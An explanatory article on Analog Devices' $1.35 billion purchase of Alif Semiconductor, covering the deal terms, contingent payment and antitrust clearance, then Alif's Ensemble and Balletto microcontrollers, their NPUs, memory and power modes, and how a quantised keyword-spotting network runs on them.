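# Analog Devices' $1.35 billion purchase of the edge AI chipmaker Alif Semiconductor

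## What Analog Devices bought, and on what terms

On 9 September 2026 Analog Devices (ADI), a large American maker of analog chips, agreed to buy Alif Semiconductor, a private company in Pleasanton, California. Alif designs microcontrollers with built-in circuits that run neural networks. Microcontrollers are small, cheap chips that control single devices, such as a doorbell or a hearing aid. ADI paid $1.35 billion in cash and may pay up to $200 million more. It announced on 3 November that it had completed the purchase.

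### The two companies

ADI was founded in 1965 and sells mostly to other manufacturers, so most people who own its chips don't know it. *Analog Devices Beats Forecasts With a Record $15.2 Billion Year* (Faisal, 2026) describes its products as the chips that turn temperature, sound and motion into digital data. This conversion of analog signals into digital ones is the core of ADI's business.

An analog quantity, such as the voltage from a microphone, varies smoothly and can take any value within its range. A digital chip works on numbers written in bits, which are 0s and 1s, so small voltage disturbances inside it do no harm as long as each bit can still be read correctly. An analog chip has no such margin. If it amplifies a microphone's signal, it also amplifies any stray disturbance at the input. Designers of analog chips therefore compete on low noise, accuracy and steadiness as the temperature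 changes, while designers of digital chips compete mainly on how much computation they can fit into a given area and amount of energy. These skills are different enough that a company that is very good at one kind of design may have little expertise in the other.

The two meet in the signal chain, the series of parts that turns a physical quantity into digital data. In a video doorbell's microphone, for example, a voice moves a membrane, and the sensor produces a voltage of perhaps a few thousandths of a volt. An amplifier increases the voltage, and a filter removes frequencies too high for the next part, a converter, to capture. The converter measures the voltage, say 16,000 times a second, and records each measurement as a 16-bit number, which can represent any of 65,536 levels. A computer can process the sound only after this conversion, which produces 256,000 bits every second.

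ADI sells parts for every stage of that chain. A summary of its November 2025 filing, in edgar.tools' *ANALOG DEVICES INC*, lists converters, amplifiers, sensors, power-management chips and radio circuits. It also lists digital signal processors and "edge processors", so ADI already sold digital chips before the Alif deal. According to Analog Devices, industrial customers brought in 45% of its $11.0 billion revenue in fiscal 2025, carmakers 30%, and communications and consumer electronics 13% each. ADI has also long added to its range by buying other companies. It completed its purchase of Maxim Integrated, another analog chipmaker, in August 2021 (Analog Devices, 2021). It closed on Empower Semiconductor, which works on power delivery for AI processors, on 7 July 2026, two months before the Alif announcement (Analog Devices, 2026).

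Syed Ali and Reza Kazerounian founded Alif in 2019. Kleiner Perkins' *Alif Semiconductor is joining Analog Devices* (2026) describes their earlier careers. Ali co-founded the chip company Cavium, took it public in 2007, grew it to more than $1 billion in annual revenue and sold it to Marvell for more than $6 billion. Kazerounian ran Atmel's microcontroller and connectivity unit until the company was sold in 2016, and before that led businesses at Freescale with more than $2.7 billion in annual revenue.

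The early team had similar backgrounds. Zaheer Syed had spent more than 17 years at Cavium, and Joy Wu had managed Cavium's finances through the sale to Marvell. Edward Youssoufian had held senior chip design roles at NXP and Atmel, and Mike Yousef had led a business worth more than $1.2 billion a year at STMicroelectronics. Atmel, Freescale, NXP and STMicroelectronics all sold microcontrollers, so Alif's founders and their colleagues had already helped run businesses in the market they were entering.

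The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins led Alif's first large funding round in 2019, when by its own account the company was "still an idea", and co-led two later rounds. Its stake in Alif makes its praise of the team less reliable, though the team members' careers are easy to check.

When Analog Devices (2026) announced the agreement, it said Alif's chips were already shipping in production, with design wins at consumer and industrial customers. A design win is a customer's decision to build a particular chip into a product. It may bring sales later, but how many depends on how well the product sells, which can take a year or more to become clear. Peddie (2026) goes further in *ADI buys Alif's AI-native microcontrollers*, writing that the chips ship in volume. Neither ADI nor Peddie named a customer or gave a number of chips, so "in production" could mean anything from thousands of units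 to many millions.

### A neural network in a doorbell

A battery-powered video doorbell shows what such a chip does, and The Next Web's *Analog Devices will pay $1.35bn for edge AI chipmaker Alif Semiconductor* (2026) also uses a doorbell as an example. The doorbell contains a button, a motion detector, a camera, a microphone, a radio that connects to the home network, and a chip that coordinates them. In a simple design that chip is a microcontroller, a small chip that combines a processor, memory and input/output circuits and controls a single device. It costs a few dollars, according to The Next Web. Unlike a laptop processor, which relies on separate memory chips and runs whatever the owner installs, a microcontroller typically runs one program for the life of the product and sleeps most of the time.

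For most of their history, microcontrollers have followed rules that programmers wrote, such as switching on a camera when a motion detector's signal rises above a threshold. This rule cannot distinguish a visitor from a branch in the wind, and it is very hard to write one that can, because visitors and branches vary too much in shape and lighting.

A neural network avoids this difficulty. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the numbers that make up a picture. Engineers train the network on a large computer by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting the weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. They usually do this once, long before anyone buys the doorbell. Using the trained network to produce an output from new data is called inference. The chip applies the procedure to a picture from the camera and produces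 a score for each category, perhaps 0.94 for a person and 0.03 for an animal. An ordinary rule can then alert the owner's phone if the score for a person exceeds 0.8.

Nearly all of the procedure consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, a step that even a modest image network repeats millions of times for a single picture. An ordinary microcontroller can do this, but it handles only one or a few steps at a time, and for each it uses energy to fetch instructions and move numbers as well as to do the arithmetic. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a circuit built to do these multiplications and additions with little energy. It has many multipliers side by side and feeds them numbers in a fixed pattern. It is of little use for anything else, so the ordinary processor stays on the chip beside it.

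Alif's chips combine the two. Unlike conventional microcontrollers, they also put memory, security, graphics, wireless connectivity and power management on the same chip as the NPUs, according to Electronic Design's *Analog Devices to Buy Edge Processor Startup for $1.35 Billion*. The larger models, which Alif calls fusion processors, add processor cores that can run Linux.

Edge AI means running a trained model on the device that collects the data, without sending the data to a data centre. A doorbell without edge AI can send its video to a server, where a much larger network analyses it, but the radio uses more power than most other parts of a small device. If the doorbell transmits a clip every time a branch moves, its battery will soon run out. According to The Next Web, a sensor with a neural processing unit (NPU) on its chip can classify what is in front of it without waking a larger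 processor or opening a radio link.

Response time is another reason to keep the work on the device, and The Next Web considers it the decisive one. A factory safety system needs an answer that always arrives within a known limit, not one that usually arrives within 40 milliseconds, and a connection to a distant server cannot guarantee that however much the customer pays. The argument is good for factories and medical devices, but it seems too strong as a general account of why inference moves onto devices. A doorbell alert can arrive a second late without harming anyone, and for anything that runs on a small battery, energy use is probably the more pressing concern. ADI's own statement listed power, latency, security and reliability together under "Physical Intelligence", the company's label for systems that sense, reason and act locally.

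### The payment

ADI agreed to pay Alif's stockholders $1.35 billion upfront in cash. Stockholders in a company like Alif are mainly founders, employees and venture investors, and the companies did not publish how the money would be divided among them. Payment in cash gave the sellers a fixed sum regardless of how ADI's shares perform, and ADI did not have to dilute its existing owners by issuing new shares. Both companies' boards approved the agreement. PJT Partners and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz advised ADI, while Qatalyst Partners and DLA Piper advised Alif.

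The $1.35 billion price was "subject to the terms of the definitive agreement", the full contract, which is not public. Such contracts usually adjust the price at closing for the seller's cash, debts and unpaid bills, and often hold back a small part for a time in case an undisclosed liability turns up. The amount paid in November may therefore have differed somewhat from $1.35 billion.

ADI may pay up to another $200 million in contingent consideration, which it would owe only if agreed conditions are met after the deal. Buyers and sellers use such payments when they cannot agree on how the business will perform.

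As an invented example, suppose both sides think Alif is worth $1.55 billion if it reaches some goal and $1.35 billion if it does not. The sellers, who know their customers, put the chance of success at 80%, so to them the company is worth $1.51 billion on average. ADI puts the chance at 40%, which gives $1.43 billion. No fixed price will satisfy both, but paying $1.35 billion now and another $200 million on success will. The two sides don't have to agree on the odds, because the price matches Alif's value in either case.

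In exchange, the sellers take on the risk of missing the goal, even though the buyer controls the budget, the prices and the order of product releases once the deal closes. Any of these can decide whether the business meets the goal, and the buyer may even save money by letting it slip by a month. Contracts therefore often spell out how the buyer must run the business until the measuring date, but the two sides still end up in court fairly often. The buyer benefits by paying less if its doubts prove right. The arrangement can also keep employees from leaving, if the people who would receive the payment are the ones doing the work.

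ADI still bears most of the risk that Alif's chips will sell poorly. It committed $1.35 billion regardless of Alif's later sales, about 87% of the $1.55 billion maximum. The Next Web described "a fifth of the value held back on performance" and inferred that ADI wanted to see the volumes before paying for them, but the $200 million held back is about 13% of the maximum.

ADI's announcement gives the maximum extra payment but not the conditions for it. *Analog Devices to buy Alif Semiconductor for $1.35 billion*, Rooprai's report for Reuters, also describes the extra payments only as contingent. Sales targets are a common condition, but so are the completion of a new chip, an order from a particular customer, and the continued employment of key engineers. Each would put a different risk on the sellers, and the size of the payment doesn't show which of them, if any, the companies chose.

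ADI's filing that day does not appear to settle the matter. secwatch.observer's *Analog Devices to acquire Alif Semiconductor for $1.35B in cash* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the filing, repeats the "up to $200M" but gives no conditions. The filing was an 8-K, the form on which listed American companies report notable events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The summary lists the 8-K, dated 9 September, under item 7.01, for information that a company chooses to share with all investors at once, and item 9.01, for attached documents. A company that signs a contract it regards as material reports it under item 1.01 and has to describe the main terms. The absence of that item suggests that ADI did not regard this contract as material. The price supports this reading, since $1.35 billion is 0.7% of ADI's market value of $191.6 billion on 19 October, as shown in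 Equibles' *ADI · Analog Devices Inc · Documents*.

If the conditions become public, it will most likely be through ADI's regular reports. Its fiscal year ended on 31 October 2026, three days before it announced the closing, so that year's annual report would treat the purchase as a later event, probably in brief. The first balance sheet to include Alif will be in the following quarter's report, which ADI filed in mid-February in each of the past two years. American accounting rules require a buyer to estimate what a contingent payment is worth at closing and to record it, normally as a liability. If the purchase is material, the buyer must also describe the arrangement. Even without that description, the size of the liability would indicate how much of the possible $200 million ADI expects to pay.

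### Clearance and closing

ADI announced the deal at 8:00 a.m. US Eastern time on 9 September and filed the 8-K nineteen minutes later. The companies expected to close before the end of 2026. The only specific condition they named was the end of the waiting period under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976. They described the other conditions as customary.

Congress passed that law because the authorities often learned of a merger only after the two businesses had mixed their staff, factories and customers, when a court could hardly separate them again. Companies that plan a purchase above a certain size ($126.4 million in 2025, adjusted yearly) must notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before completing it. They must then wait, normally for 30 days, while officials look at whether the deal would weaken competition. If the officials do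 nothing, the companies may complete the deal when the period expires. If they want to look further, they issue a second request, a demand for documents and data that prevents closing until both companies have complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. The agencies can also end the wait early.

Analog Devices (2026) announced on 3 November, shortly after the American stock markets closed, that it had completed the purchase. Evertiq's *Analog Devices completes acquisition of Alif Semiconductor* (2026) reported the news ten days later. The waiting period must have expired or ended early by 3 November, because the companies could not lawfully have closed the deal while it was running.

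The purchase closed 55 days after it was announced. That was enough time for the companies to prepare their notifications, wait out one 30-day period and finish the paperwork. A second request usually adds many months, so the agencies almost certainly did not make one. This is not surprising, because ADI sold mainly analog parts and Alif sold digital ones, and a customer who needs both does not choose between them. ADI's purchase of Maxim, a direct competitor in analog chips with customers worldwide, took more than a year to close after it was announced, and the Chinese competition authority was among the last to approve it. For the Alif purchase, ADI mentioned no competition authority outside the United States.

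Letting the waiting period expire is weaker than approving the deal, because the agency gives no opinion and can still challenge the deal later, although it rarely does. Notifications are confidential, and the agencies do not normally comment on deals they let pass. Evertiq's report of the closing contains no remark from either agency, which is consistent with an uneventful review.

### Staff, leaders and brand

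ADI's published remarks on the closing focused more on technology than on people. Vincent Roche, its chief executive and chair, welcomed the Alif team and said he looked forward to a deep integration of the two companies' technologies, according to the Chinese version of the statement, which 李 reported in *Analog Devices完成收購Alif Semiconductor 結合AI原生處理技術拓展實體智慧應用* for the Taiwanese outlet China Times. The passage that Evertiq quotes in English is about customers and products. Neither report mentions a post at ADI for Ali or Kazerounian, whether Alif will remain a separate unit, or whether any jobs will be cut.

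In September Kazerounian, as Alif's president, spoke of what "we" could do together with ADI, and Kleiner Perkins looked forward to what the team would build there. Both remarks suggest that the team meant to stay, but people tend to say such things on the day of a sale. ADI's announcement also listed the loss of key personnel and difficulties in integrating the business among the risks of the deal. Almost every announcement of this kind lists these risks, but they matter more than usual here because a young chip company consists largely of its designs and the engineers who know how to extend them. If the engineers leave, the buyer is left with a product line that will become outdated.

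The only small hint about the brand's future is the file name of an image released with the completion announcement, which describes the image as a "lockup" of Alif Semiconductor and ADI. Designers use that word for a fixed arrangement of names and logos. ADI had evidently prepared a joint logo by the day of closing, so it probably meant to keep the Alif name for a while, at least on products that customers already knew by it.

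## How Alif's chips are built

Alif sells two families of chips. Ensemble ranges from microcontrollers with one processor core to fusion processors with four, and Balletto adds a radio to a small single-core chip. The main cores and the NPUs in both families come from Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to chipmakers. Alif chose the blocks, connected them and built the system that switches them on and off.

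### The two families

Ensemble came in two generations. CNX Software's *Alif Ensemble Cortex-A32 & Cortex-M55 chips feature Ethos-U55 AI accelerator* (2022) listed the original four series, E1, E3, E5 and E7. The E4, E6 and E8 followed in August 2025, with the same processor cores as the E3, E5 and E7 respectively. According to CNX Software's 2025 article on their launch, all three add a newer NPU, Arm's Ethos-U85, to the two older Ethos-U55s.

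The table below is based on a product brochure, Alif Semiconductor's *The future of intelligent microcontrollers* (2025). MRAM keeps programs and network weights when the power is off, and SRAM is working memory. A range means the series comes in several versions.

| Series | Cortex-M55 cores | Cortex-A32 cores | NPUs | MRAM (MB) | SRAM (MB) | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balletto B1 | 1 | none | up to 1 Ethos-U55 | 1.0–1.8 | 1.0–2.0 | Bluetooth LE 5.3, 802.15.4 |
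| Ensemble E1C | 1 | none | up to 1 Ethos-U55 | 0.5–1.9 | 0.5–2.0 | none |
| Ensemble E1 | 1 | none | 1 Ethos-U55 | 1.5 | 4.5 | none |
| Ensemble E3 | 2 | none | up to 2 Ethos-U55 | 1.5–5.5 | 3.75–13.5 | none |
| Ensemble E4 | 2 | none | 2 Ethos-U55, 1 Ethos-U85 | 5.5 | 9.75 | none |
| Ensemble E5 | 2 | 1 | 2 Ethos-U55 | 5.5 | 8.25–13.5 | none |
| Ensemble E6 | 2 | 1 | 2 Ethos-U55, 1 Ethos-U85 | 5.5 | 9.75 | none |
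| Ensemble E7 | 2 | 2 | 2 Ethos-U55 | 5.5 | 13.5 | none |
| Ensemble E8 | 2 | 2 | 2 Ethos-U55, 1 Ethos-U85 | 5.5 | 9.75 | none |

According to the brochure's text, every Ensemble chip has at least one NPU, but gaps in the product table suggest that some of the smallest E1C and B1 versions have none.

The E4, E6 and E8 have the same memory and come in the same packages. Zephyr Project's *Alif Ensemble E8 Development Kit*, part of the documentation for an open-source operating system, describes one board that can behave as any of the three. Alif probably makes all three from the same silicon design and enables different cores on each. Chipmakers often do this because the masks for a new chip cost millions of dollars. It also lets customers develop on the largest chip and then buy the cheapest one that can run their product.

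Balletto dates from April 2024. Oliver (2024) reported in *Alif Semiconductor Announces BLE and Matter Wireless Microcontroller With Neural Co-Processor* that Alif aimed it at wireless earbuds, where a neural network can suppress noise or pick out one voice. Balletto's radio handles Bluetooth Low Energy and 802.15.4, a standard that some smart-home networks use. According to Alif Semiconductor's *Balletto*, a separate co-processor runs the wireless networking software, so radio traffic does not interrupt the main core.

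Only Alif's Balletto chips combine an NPU with wireless connectivity, although Electronic Design listed that connectivity as a feature of Alif's chips in general. No chip in the table has both a radio and an Ethos-U85, so a manufacturer that wants to run a small language model in a wireless device has to pair an E4, E6 or E8 with a separate radio chip.

### Processor cores

The E8 contains every kind of block that Ensemble offers. The E8 figures below come from its datasheet, Alif Semiconductor's *Ensemble Family E8 Series* (2026). They are Alif's own laboratory values, and a few entries are still marked "TBD".

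The two Cortex-M55 cores do real-time work, such as stopping a motor when it reaches its limit, where a late response can be as bad as a wrong one. When something happens outside the core, a signal called an interrupt makes the core leave its current task and run a short routine for that event. Each M55 has its own tightly coupled memory, which always delivers data in one clock cycle to keep the delay predictable. One M55 runs at up to 400 MHz and has 1.25 MB of this memory. The other runs at up to 160 MHz and has 0.5 MB, which Alif built from memory cells that leak very little current.

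The two Cortex-A32 cores run at up to 800 MHz and are better suited to large programs than to programs that need precise timing. They rely on caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. When a core needs data that isn't in the cache, it has to wait, so it is hard to predict exactly how long a routine will take. Each core also has a memory management unit, which gives every program its own range of addresses so that a faulty program cannot overwrite another.

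Standard Linux needs a memory management unit, which the M55 lacks. Linux is useful because it comes with software for networks, files and displays that the device manufacturer would otherwise have to write or buy. On the E8, it can run on the A32 cores while the M55 cores control a motor or process sound from a microphone. Alif says that Linux can run from the on-chip memory alone, but this must be a heavily trimmed version because the chip has less than 10 MB of SRAM.

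### Memory

SRAM is fast but loses its contents without power. MRAM stores each bit in a tiny magnetic element, which keeps its state when the device is off. Most microcontrollers use flash memory for this instead. Flash has to erase a whole block, often several kilobytes, before writing new data there, whereas the E8's MRAM can rewrite 16 bytes at a time.

Reading from MRAM is much slower than reading from SRAM. The MRAM delivers 16 bytes per cycle at 66 MHz, or at most about 1.06 billion bytes a second, while the Ethos-U85 can read up to 12.8 billion bytes a second from the main SRAM. A designer will therefore usually want a network's weights in SRAM while the network runs. The E8 also has two external memory ports, each of which can carry up to 800 million bytes a second, but moving data on and off the chip generally takes more energy than keeping it inside.

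### The Ethos-U55 and the Ethos-U85

Chipmakers call a multiplication and the addition that follows it a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and count it as two operations. The Ethos-U85 performs up to 256 MACs per clock cycle at up to 400 MHz, or about 204 billion operations a second, and the larger of the E8's two Ethos-U55s has the same figures. The smaller U55 performs 128 MACs per cycle at up to 160 MHz, which works out to 41 billion operations a second. Alif lists 46 billion, which would require a 180 MHz clock. The datasheet doesn't explain the difference, which also inflates its total of 454 billion for the whole chip.

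The U85 thus has no more arithmetic capacity than the larger U55 beside it, but it has faster access to memory. Both designs run convolutional networks, which mostly analyse pictures, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence such as sound step by step. Unlike the U55, the U85 also supports transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

Almost every multiplication in a convolutional network uses a weight, a number that stays the same after training. Software can compress the weights and put them in the right order before the product is sold, and the U55 decompresses them as it reads them. A transformer also has a step called attention, which compares every part of the input with every other part. A sentence of 64 word pieces requires 64 × 64, or 4,096, comparisons. Each one multiplies two lists of numbers that the network has just computed from the sentence,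 so software can't prepare them in advance.

Alif Semiconductor's datasheet for the U55 lists operations that add or multiply two arrays number by number, but not the multiplication of two computed matrices, which attention requires. A designer running a transformer on a U55 will probably have to leave those matrix multiplications to the processor core, which is much slower at them.

Transformers also need faster memory. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at thousands of positions in an image, so the NPU can fetch a weight once and use it many times. A language model that generates one word piece at a time uses most of its weights only once per piece. At 8 bits per weight, the U85's multipliers would need 102 billion bytes a second to run at full speed.

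The larger U55 can read 3.2 billion bytes a second from the main SRAM. The U85 can read 6.4 billion, or 12.8 billion if the software spreads the data across both halves of the SRAM. When each weight is used only once, the U85 could be up to four times as fast as the larger U55, which has the same number of multipliers. Even then, the U85 would use only about an eighth of its arithmetic capacity, or somewhat more if the weights compress well, so the figure of 204 billion operations a second is a poor guide to how fast the chip can generate text.

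Arm executive Paul Williamson called Alif's chip the world's first microcontroller for AI devices to include a U85, according to *Alif Enables Generative AI on a Microcontroller with Its Second-Generation Ensemble Chips*. Arm has an interest in making this claim, but a competitor could easily have disproved it. The best-known figure for the new generation is 36 milliwatts for running a small language model on an E4. Kleiner Perkins notes that this figure comes from Alif's own tests.

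### Security, graphics and cameras

When the E8 is switched on, a block called the secure enclave starts first. It has its own processor and memory, and the other cores can communicate with it only through messages. Its first program, stored in memory that can't be changed after manufacture, checks the certificate of the next piece of startup software before running it. The enclave then divides the memory and peripherals among the cores, sets hardware firewalls to enforce the division, and checks the signatures on the manufacturer's own programs before the other cores start. If an attacker replaces the program in a doorbell but does not have the manufacturer's key, the new program will not run.

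The E8 can also decrypt data while reading it from external memory, without losing speed. This is useful for a company that has spent a lot of money training a network, since a competitor who copies the memory chip gets only encrypted data.

The graphics processor (GPU) draws only two-dimensional shapes, lines and textures for a display. Unlike the GPUs that train neural networks in data centres, it does not run neural networks.

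The E8 can connect to two cameras through a fast standard interface. Each pixel of a typical image sensor measures only one of three colours, so an image signal processor fills in the other two. It also corrects the exposure and crops or shrinks the picture to the size the network needs. Without this circuit, a core would have to do this work for up to two million pixels, as often as 60 times a second. A second circuit compresses pictures into JPEGs before the device stores or sends them.

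### Three power regions

With every core and NPU busy, the E8 draws 122 milliamperes (mA) at 3.3 volts, so a 2,000 mAh battery would last only about 16 hours. Alif therefore divided the chip into three regions:

- The always-on region has power whenever the battery is connected. It contains a clock, timers, a few input pins and a comparator, which detects when a voltage crosses a threshold.
- The high-efficiency region contains the slower M55, the smaller U55, and inputs for microphones and a simple camera.
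- The high-performance region contains everything large: the faster M55, both A32 cores, the larger U55, the U85, the main SRAM, the MRAM, and the graphics and camera circuits. It also contains the secure enclave.

A chip can save energy in an idle block by stopping its clock or cutting its power. Stopping the clock ends the switching that uses most of the energy, and the block can resume almost at once, but its transistors still leak a little current. Cutting the power stops the leakage too, but the block takes longer to restart and loses its contents unless a small separate supply preserves them. Alif also uses a manufacturing process called FD-SOI, which places a thin insulating layer under the transistors to reduce leakage.

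Inside the three regions, the E8 has eight power domains that it can control separately. Alif calls the control system aiPM, for autonomous intelligent power management. Software sets the rules in advance, and small hardware controllers then switch the domains on and off without waiting for a core to tell them. The datasheet defines five modes:

| Mode | State of the chip | Current at 3.3 V | Time to resume work |
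|---|---|---|---|
| GO | At least one core is running | 0.8–122 mA | none |
| READY | Cores stand still with their clocks off | 1.5–13 mA | under 0.2 microseconds |
| IDLE | Cores are off, some peripherals can run | 4–5 mA | 2–4 microseconds |
| STANDBY | High-performance region is off, a few simple inputs work | 0.06 mA | 5 microseconds |
| STOP | Only the always-on region and any preserved memory have power | 0.0009–0.0036 mA | 1.1 milliseconds |

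Alif Semiconductor lists these modes from highest to lowest consumption, but its figures don't quite follow that order. IDLE, with every core off, draws more than the lowest-power READY case, which keeps the slower M55 powered. This is probably because the IDLE figures include the main peripherals in the high-performance region and the READY case does not. A designer can therefore save more power by keeping the high-performance region off than by turning off the slower M55.

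### How a sound wakes the larger NPU

Suppose a doorbell with an E8 must respond to a spoken phrase. While the street is quiet, the high-performance region is off. The slower M55 has power but its clock is stopped, and the chip draws about 1.5 mA, not counting the microphone. A direct memory access (DMA) controller, a circuit that moves data without using a core, copies the sound into the M55's memory. At 256,000 bits a second, one second of sound takes 32 kilobytes. The M55 has 256 kilobytes for data, so it can keep the last second or two and still have room for a small network.

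After every batch of measurements, perhaps 20 milliseconds of sound, an interrupt restarts the M55's clock, and the core checks whether the sound is louder than the background. If it is, the core measures the sound's strength at different frequencies and passes the result to the smaller U55, an NPU running a network that only recognises the phrase. If the score is low, as it should be for a slamming car door, the M55 stops again.

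If the score is high, the program on the M55 requests power for the domain that contains the U85. The controller for that domain is in the high-efficiency region, so it can work while the high-performance region is off. The graphics circuits, main camera inputs and Ethernet connection share the U85's domain, so they receive power too, although their clocks can stay off.

The U85 then needs its weights, which the chip has to copy from MRAM if the main SRAM has been without power. The datasheet gives the MRAM's current at 40 MHz as 10.4 mA, and at that speed copying 4 MB takes about 6.5 milliseconds. Preserving 4 MB of SRAM all the time instead takes 0.017 mA, which uses as much charge in four seconds as the MRAM does during one copy. Other parts of the chip also draw current during the copy, so the real break-even point is later, but probably still under a minute. For a doorbell that detects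 the phrase a few times a day, it is better to let the SRAM lose its contents, despite the short delay.

Once the weights are in place, the U85 reads the stored sound, including the beginning of the phrase, and runs a larger network, such as one that turns speech into text. The faster M55 and the A32 cores can apparently stay off. Each U55 belongs to one M55, but Alif describes the U85 as for general use, which implies that the slower M55 can start it. When the network finishes, the slower M55 acts on the result and the power controller can turn the large domain off again.

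Listening in this way would empty the 2,000 mAh battery in about eight weeks, even if no one ever spoke. STOP mode draws so little that the battery would reach the end of its shelf life first, but the digital microphone inputs have no power in that mode. A designer could instead connect an analog microphone, through an amplifier, to the comparator in the always-on region. A loud sound would then wake the chip. The secure enclave would start first, identify the core that should handle the event and boot it. The chip would miss about 1.1 milliseconds of sound, much less than a syllable. This design would work well in a quiet garden but badly on a busy road, where passing cars would keep waking the chip.

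### What Alif designed itself

Arm supplied the Cortex cores, the NPUs, the interrupt controllers, the debugging circuits and the standard for connecting blocks. Other companies can license the same designs, and some of Alif's rivals have.

Alif's own contribution is mainly what lies between these blocks. Alif describes a common "fabric" of connections, peripherals, firewalls, power management and interrupt handling that its chips share, which makes it easier for Alif to develop new versions and for customers to reuse their software. Alif's design also affects how fast the U85 gets data. Arm gave the NPU wide memory ports, but they would be of little use if the rest of the chip were too slow, so Alif divided the main SRAM into two blocks that the NPU can read in parallel.

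It is hard to tell exactly how much of the power management Alif designed itself. Alif calls it aiPM, but the datasheet lists some of the controllers as Power Policy Units, and Arm publishes a specification for units of that name, so part of the system probably follows Arm's designs too. Alif itself appears to have chosen the regions, what goes into each and the rules for waking them. A competitor with the same Arm licences would still have to design and test all of this, which usually takes several years.

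### Named products

Alif's product pages suggest many uses for its chips but don't name any products that use them. *Tri-Core Fusion Processor* recommends the E5 for smart lighting, security cameras and industrial control systems, and *Quad-Core Gen AI Fusion Processor* recommends the E8 for barcode scanners, thermal imaging and medical devices.

Brilliant Labs, which makes smart glasses, is one customer that has named itself. Road to VR's *Brilliant Labs Unveils All-day Smart Glasses with Color Display* reported that the company's Halo glasses weigh just over 40 grams and use Alif's B1 chip, and that pre-orders would start at $300. Alif Semiconductor's *Powering the future of smart glasses* says that the B1 handles nearly all of the product's intelligence, perception and connectivity.

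This seems exaggerated. Halo has a real-time voice assistant, and such assistants normally depend on a large language model. The B1 has at most 2 MB of SRAM and an NPU that does not support transformers, so the model almost certainly runs on a phone or a server. The B1 could still recognise a spoken command, process images from the camera and manage the connection.

Brilliant Labs and Alif Semiconductor have also announced that they will jointly define a chip for the next generation of glasses. According to the announcement, Halo "will be powered by" the B1. This confirms that Brilliant Labs chose the B1, but not that any customer had received the glasses.

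## How a neural network runs on a chip this small

The doorbell in the last section needs a network that recognises a spoken phrase, a task called keyword spotting. It is a good example to follow from training to the finished device because engineers have used it to test small chips for almost a decade and have published the networks' layers, accuracy and running times.

### The network

*Hello Edge* (2017) compared several types of keyword-spotting network under the memory and speed limits of microcontrollers. A depthwise-separable convolutional network, or DS-CNN, was the most accurate at all three sizes, scoring 94.4%, 94.9% and 95.4%.

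The processor core cuts one second of sound into 49 short slices and describes each with ten numbers, which roughly give the shape of its frequency spectrum. The DS-CNN takes these 490 numbers, rather than the raw sound, as its input and treats them as a small picture.

*An Empirical Study of Low Precision Quantization for TinyML* (2022) lists the layers of one small version. The first layer slides 64 filters over the picture and produces 64 smaller pictures, called channels, with 125 positions each. Four pairs of layers follow. In each pair, a depthwise layer filters every channel separately, and a pointwise layer then mixes the channels at each position. An ordinary convolution would do both at once but need 4.6 million multiply-accumulates (MACs) instead of the pair's 584,000. The last layer turns the result into 12 scores.

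| Layers | Calculation | MACs |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 125 positions × 64 filters × 40 weights | 320,000 |
| Four depthwise layers | 4 × 125 × 64 × 9 | 288,000 |
| Four pointwise layers | 4 × 125 × 64 × 64 | 2,048,000 |
| Final scores | 64 × 12 | 768 |
| Total | | 2,656,768 |

The calculation, which assumes the usual 3 × 3 depthwise filters, also gives about 22,000 weights. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) reports 38,600 parameters for the DS-CNN in its tests, so the versions or the counting methods must differ, but either network is tiny for Alif's chips.

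Engineers train the network on thousands of labelled recordings. Google published one such set, with words like "yes", "stop" and "left". A doorbell maker would need recordings of many speakers saying its own phrase, and many hours of other speech and street noise so that the network learns what to ignore.

### From 32 bits to 8

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent both very small and very large values. Quantisation stores the network's numbers in fewer bits, typically 8. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the software chooses a scale and a zero point for each group of numbers:

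real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

Suppose the outputs of a layer lie between −0.50 and 2.05. Dividing this range into 255 steps gives a scale of 0.01. If the integer −128 stands for −0.50, the zero point must be −78, because 0.01 × (−128 + 78) = −0.50. The software stores an output of 0.734 as −5, which stands for 0.01 × (−5 + 78) = 0.73. The rounding error is 0.004. For any value in the range, the error is at most half the scale, or 0.005. A value above the range, such as 3.0, becomes 2.05.

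The chip can multiply these integers directly. A weight of 0.25 with a scale of 0.005 and a zero point of 0 becomes 50. The NPU multiplies 50 by 73 and adds the product, 3,650, to a running total, usually a 32-bit integer. It applies the scales once, after it has added up all the products for an output. For this product alone, 3,650 × 0.005 × 0.01 gives 0.1825, while multiplying the unrounded numbers gives 0.1835.

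Weights stored in 8 bits take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit weights, and a circuit that multiplies 8-bit integers is much smaller than one that multiplies 32-bit floating-point numbers. Rounding to 8 bits can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies between networks. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, the DS-CNN's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.6%. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) reports a drop from 99.14% to 97.06% for another network, which more than tripled its error rate. Engineers can often recover part of the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it.

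Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may save little energy on a chip without an NPU. In *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026), an inference on one ordinary microcontroller used 5.84 millijoules (mJ) with 8-bit numbers and 6.34 mJ with 16-bit ones. A millijoule is the energy a one-milliwatt device uses in a second.

Some designers use fewer than 8 bits. *MicroNets* (2020) found that a large keyword network with 4-bit weights was half a percentage point more accurate than a medium-sized one with 8-bit weights. ADI's MAX78000, a microcontroller with an ADI-designed neural accelerator, supports 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-bit weights.

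### Compiling for the NPU

Arm's *ML Developers Guide for Cortex-M Processors and Ethos-U NPU* (2023) describes how a quantised network becomes a program for an Ethos NPU. A compiler called Vela compresses the weights, groups the operations that the NPU supports and translates each group into a list of commands. Vela does no further rounding, so the compiled network gives exactly the same outputs as the quantised one.

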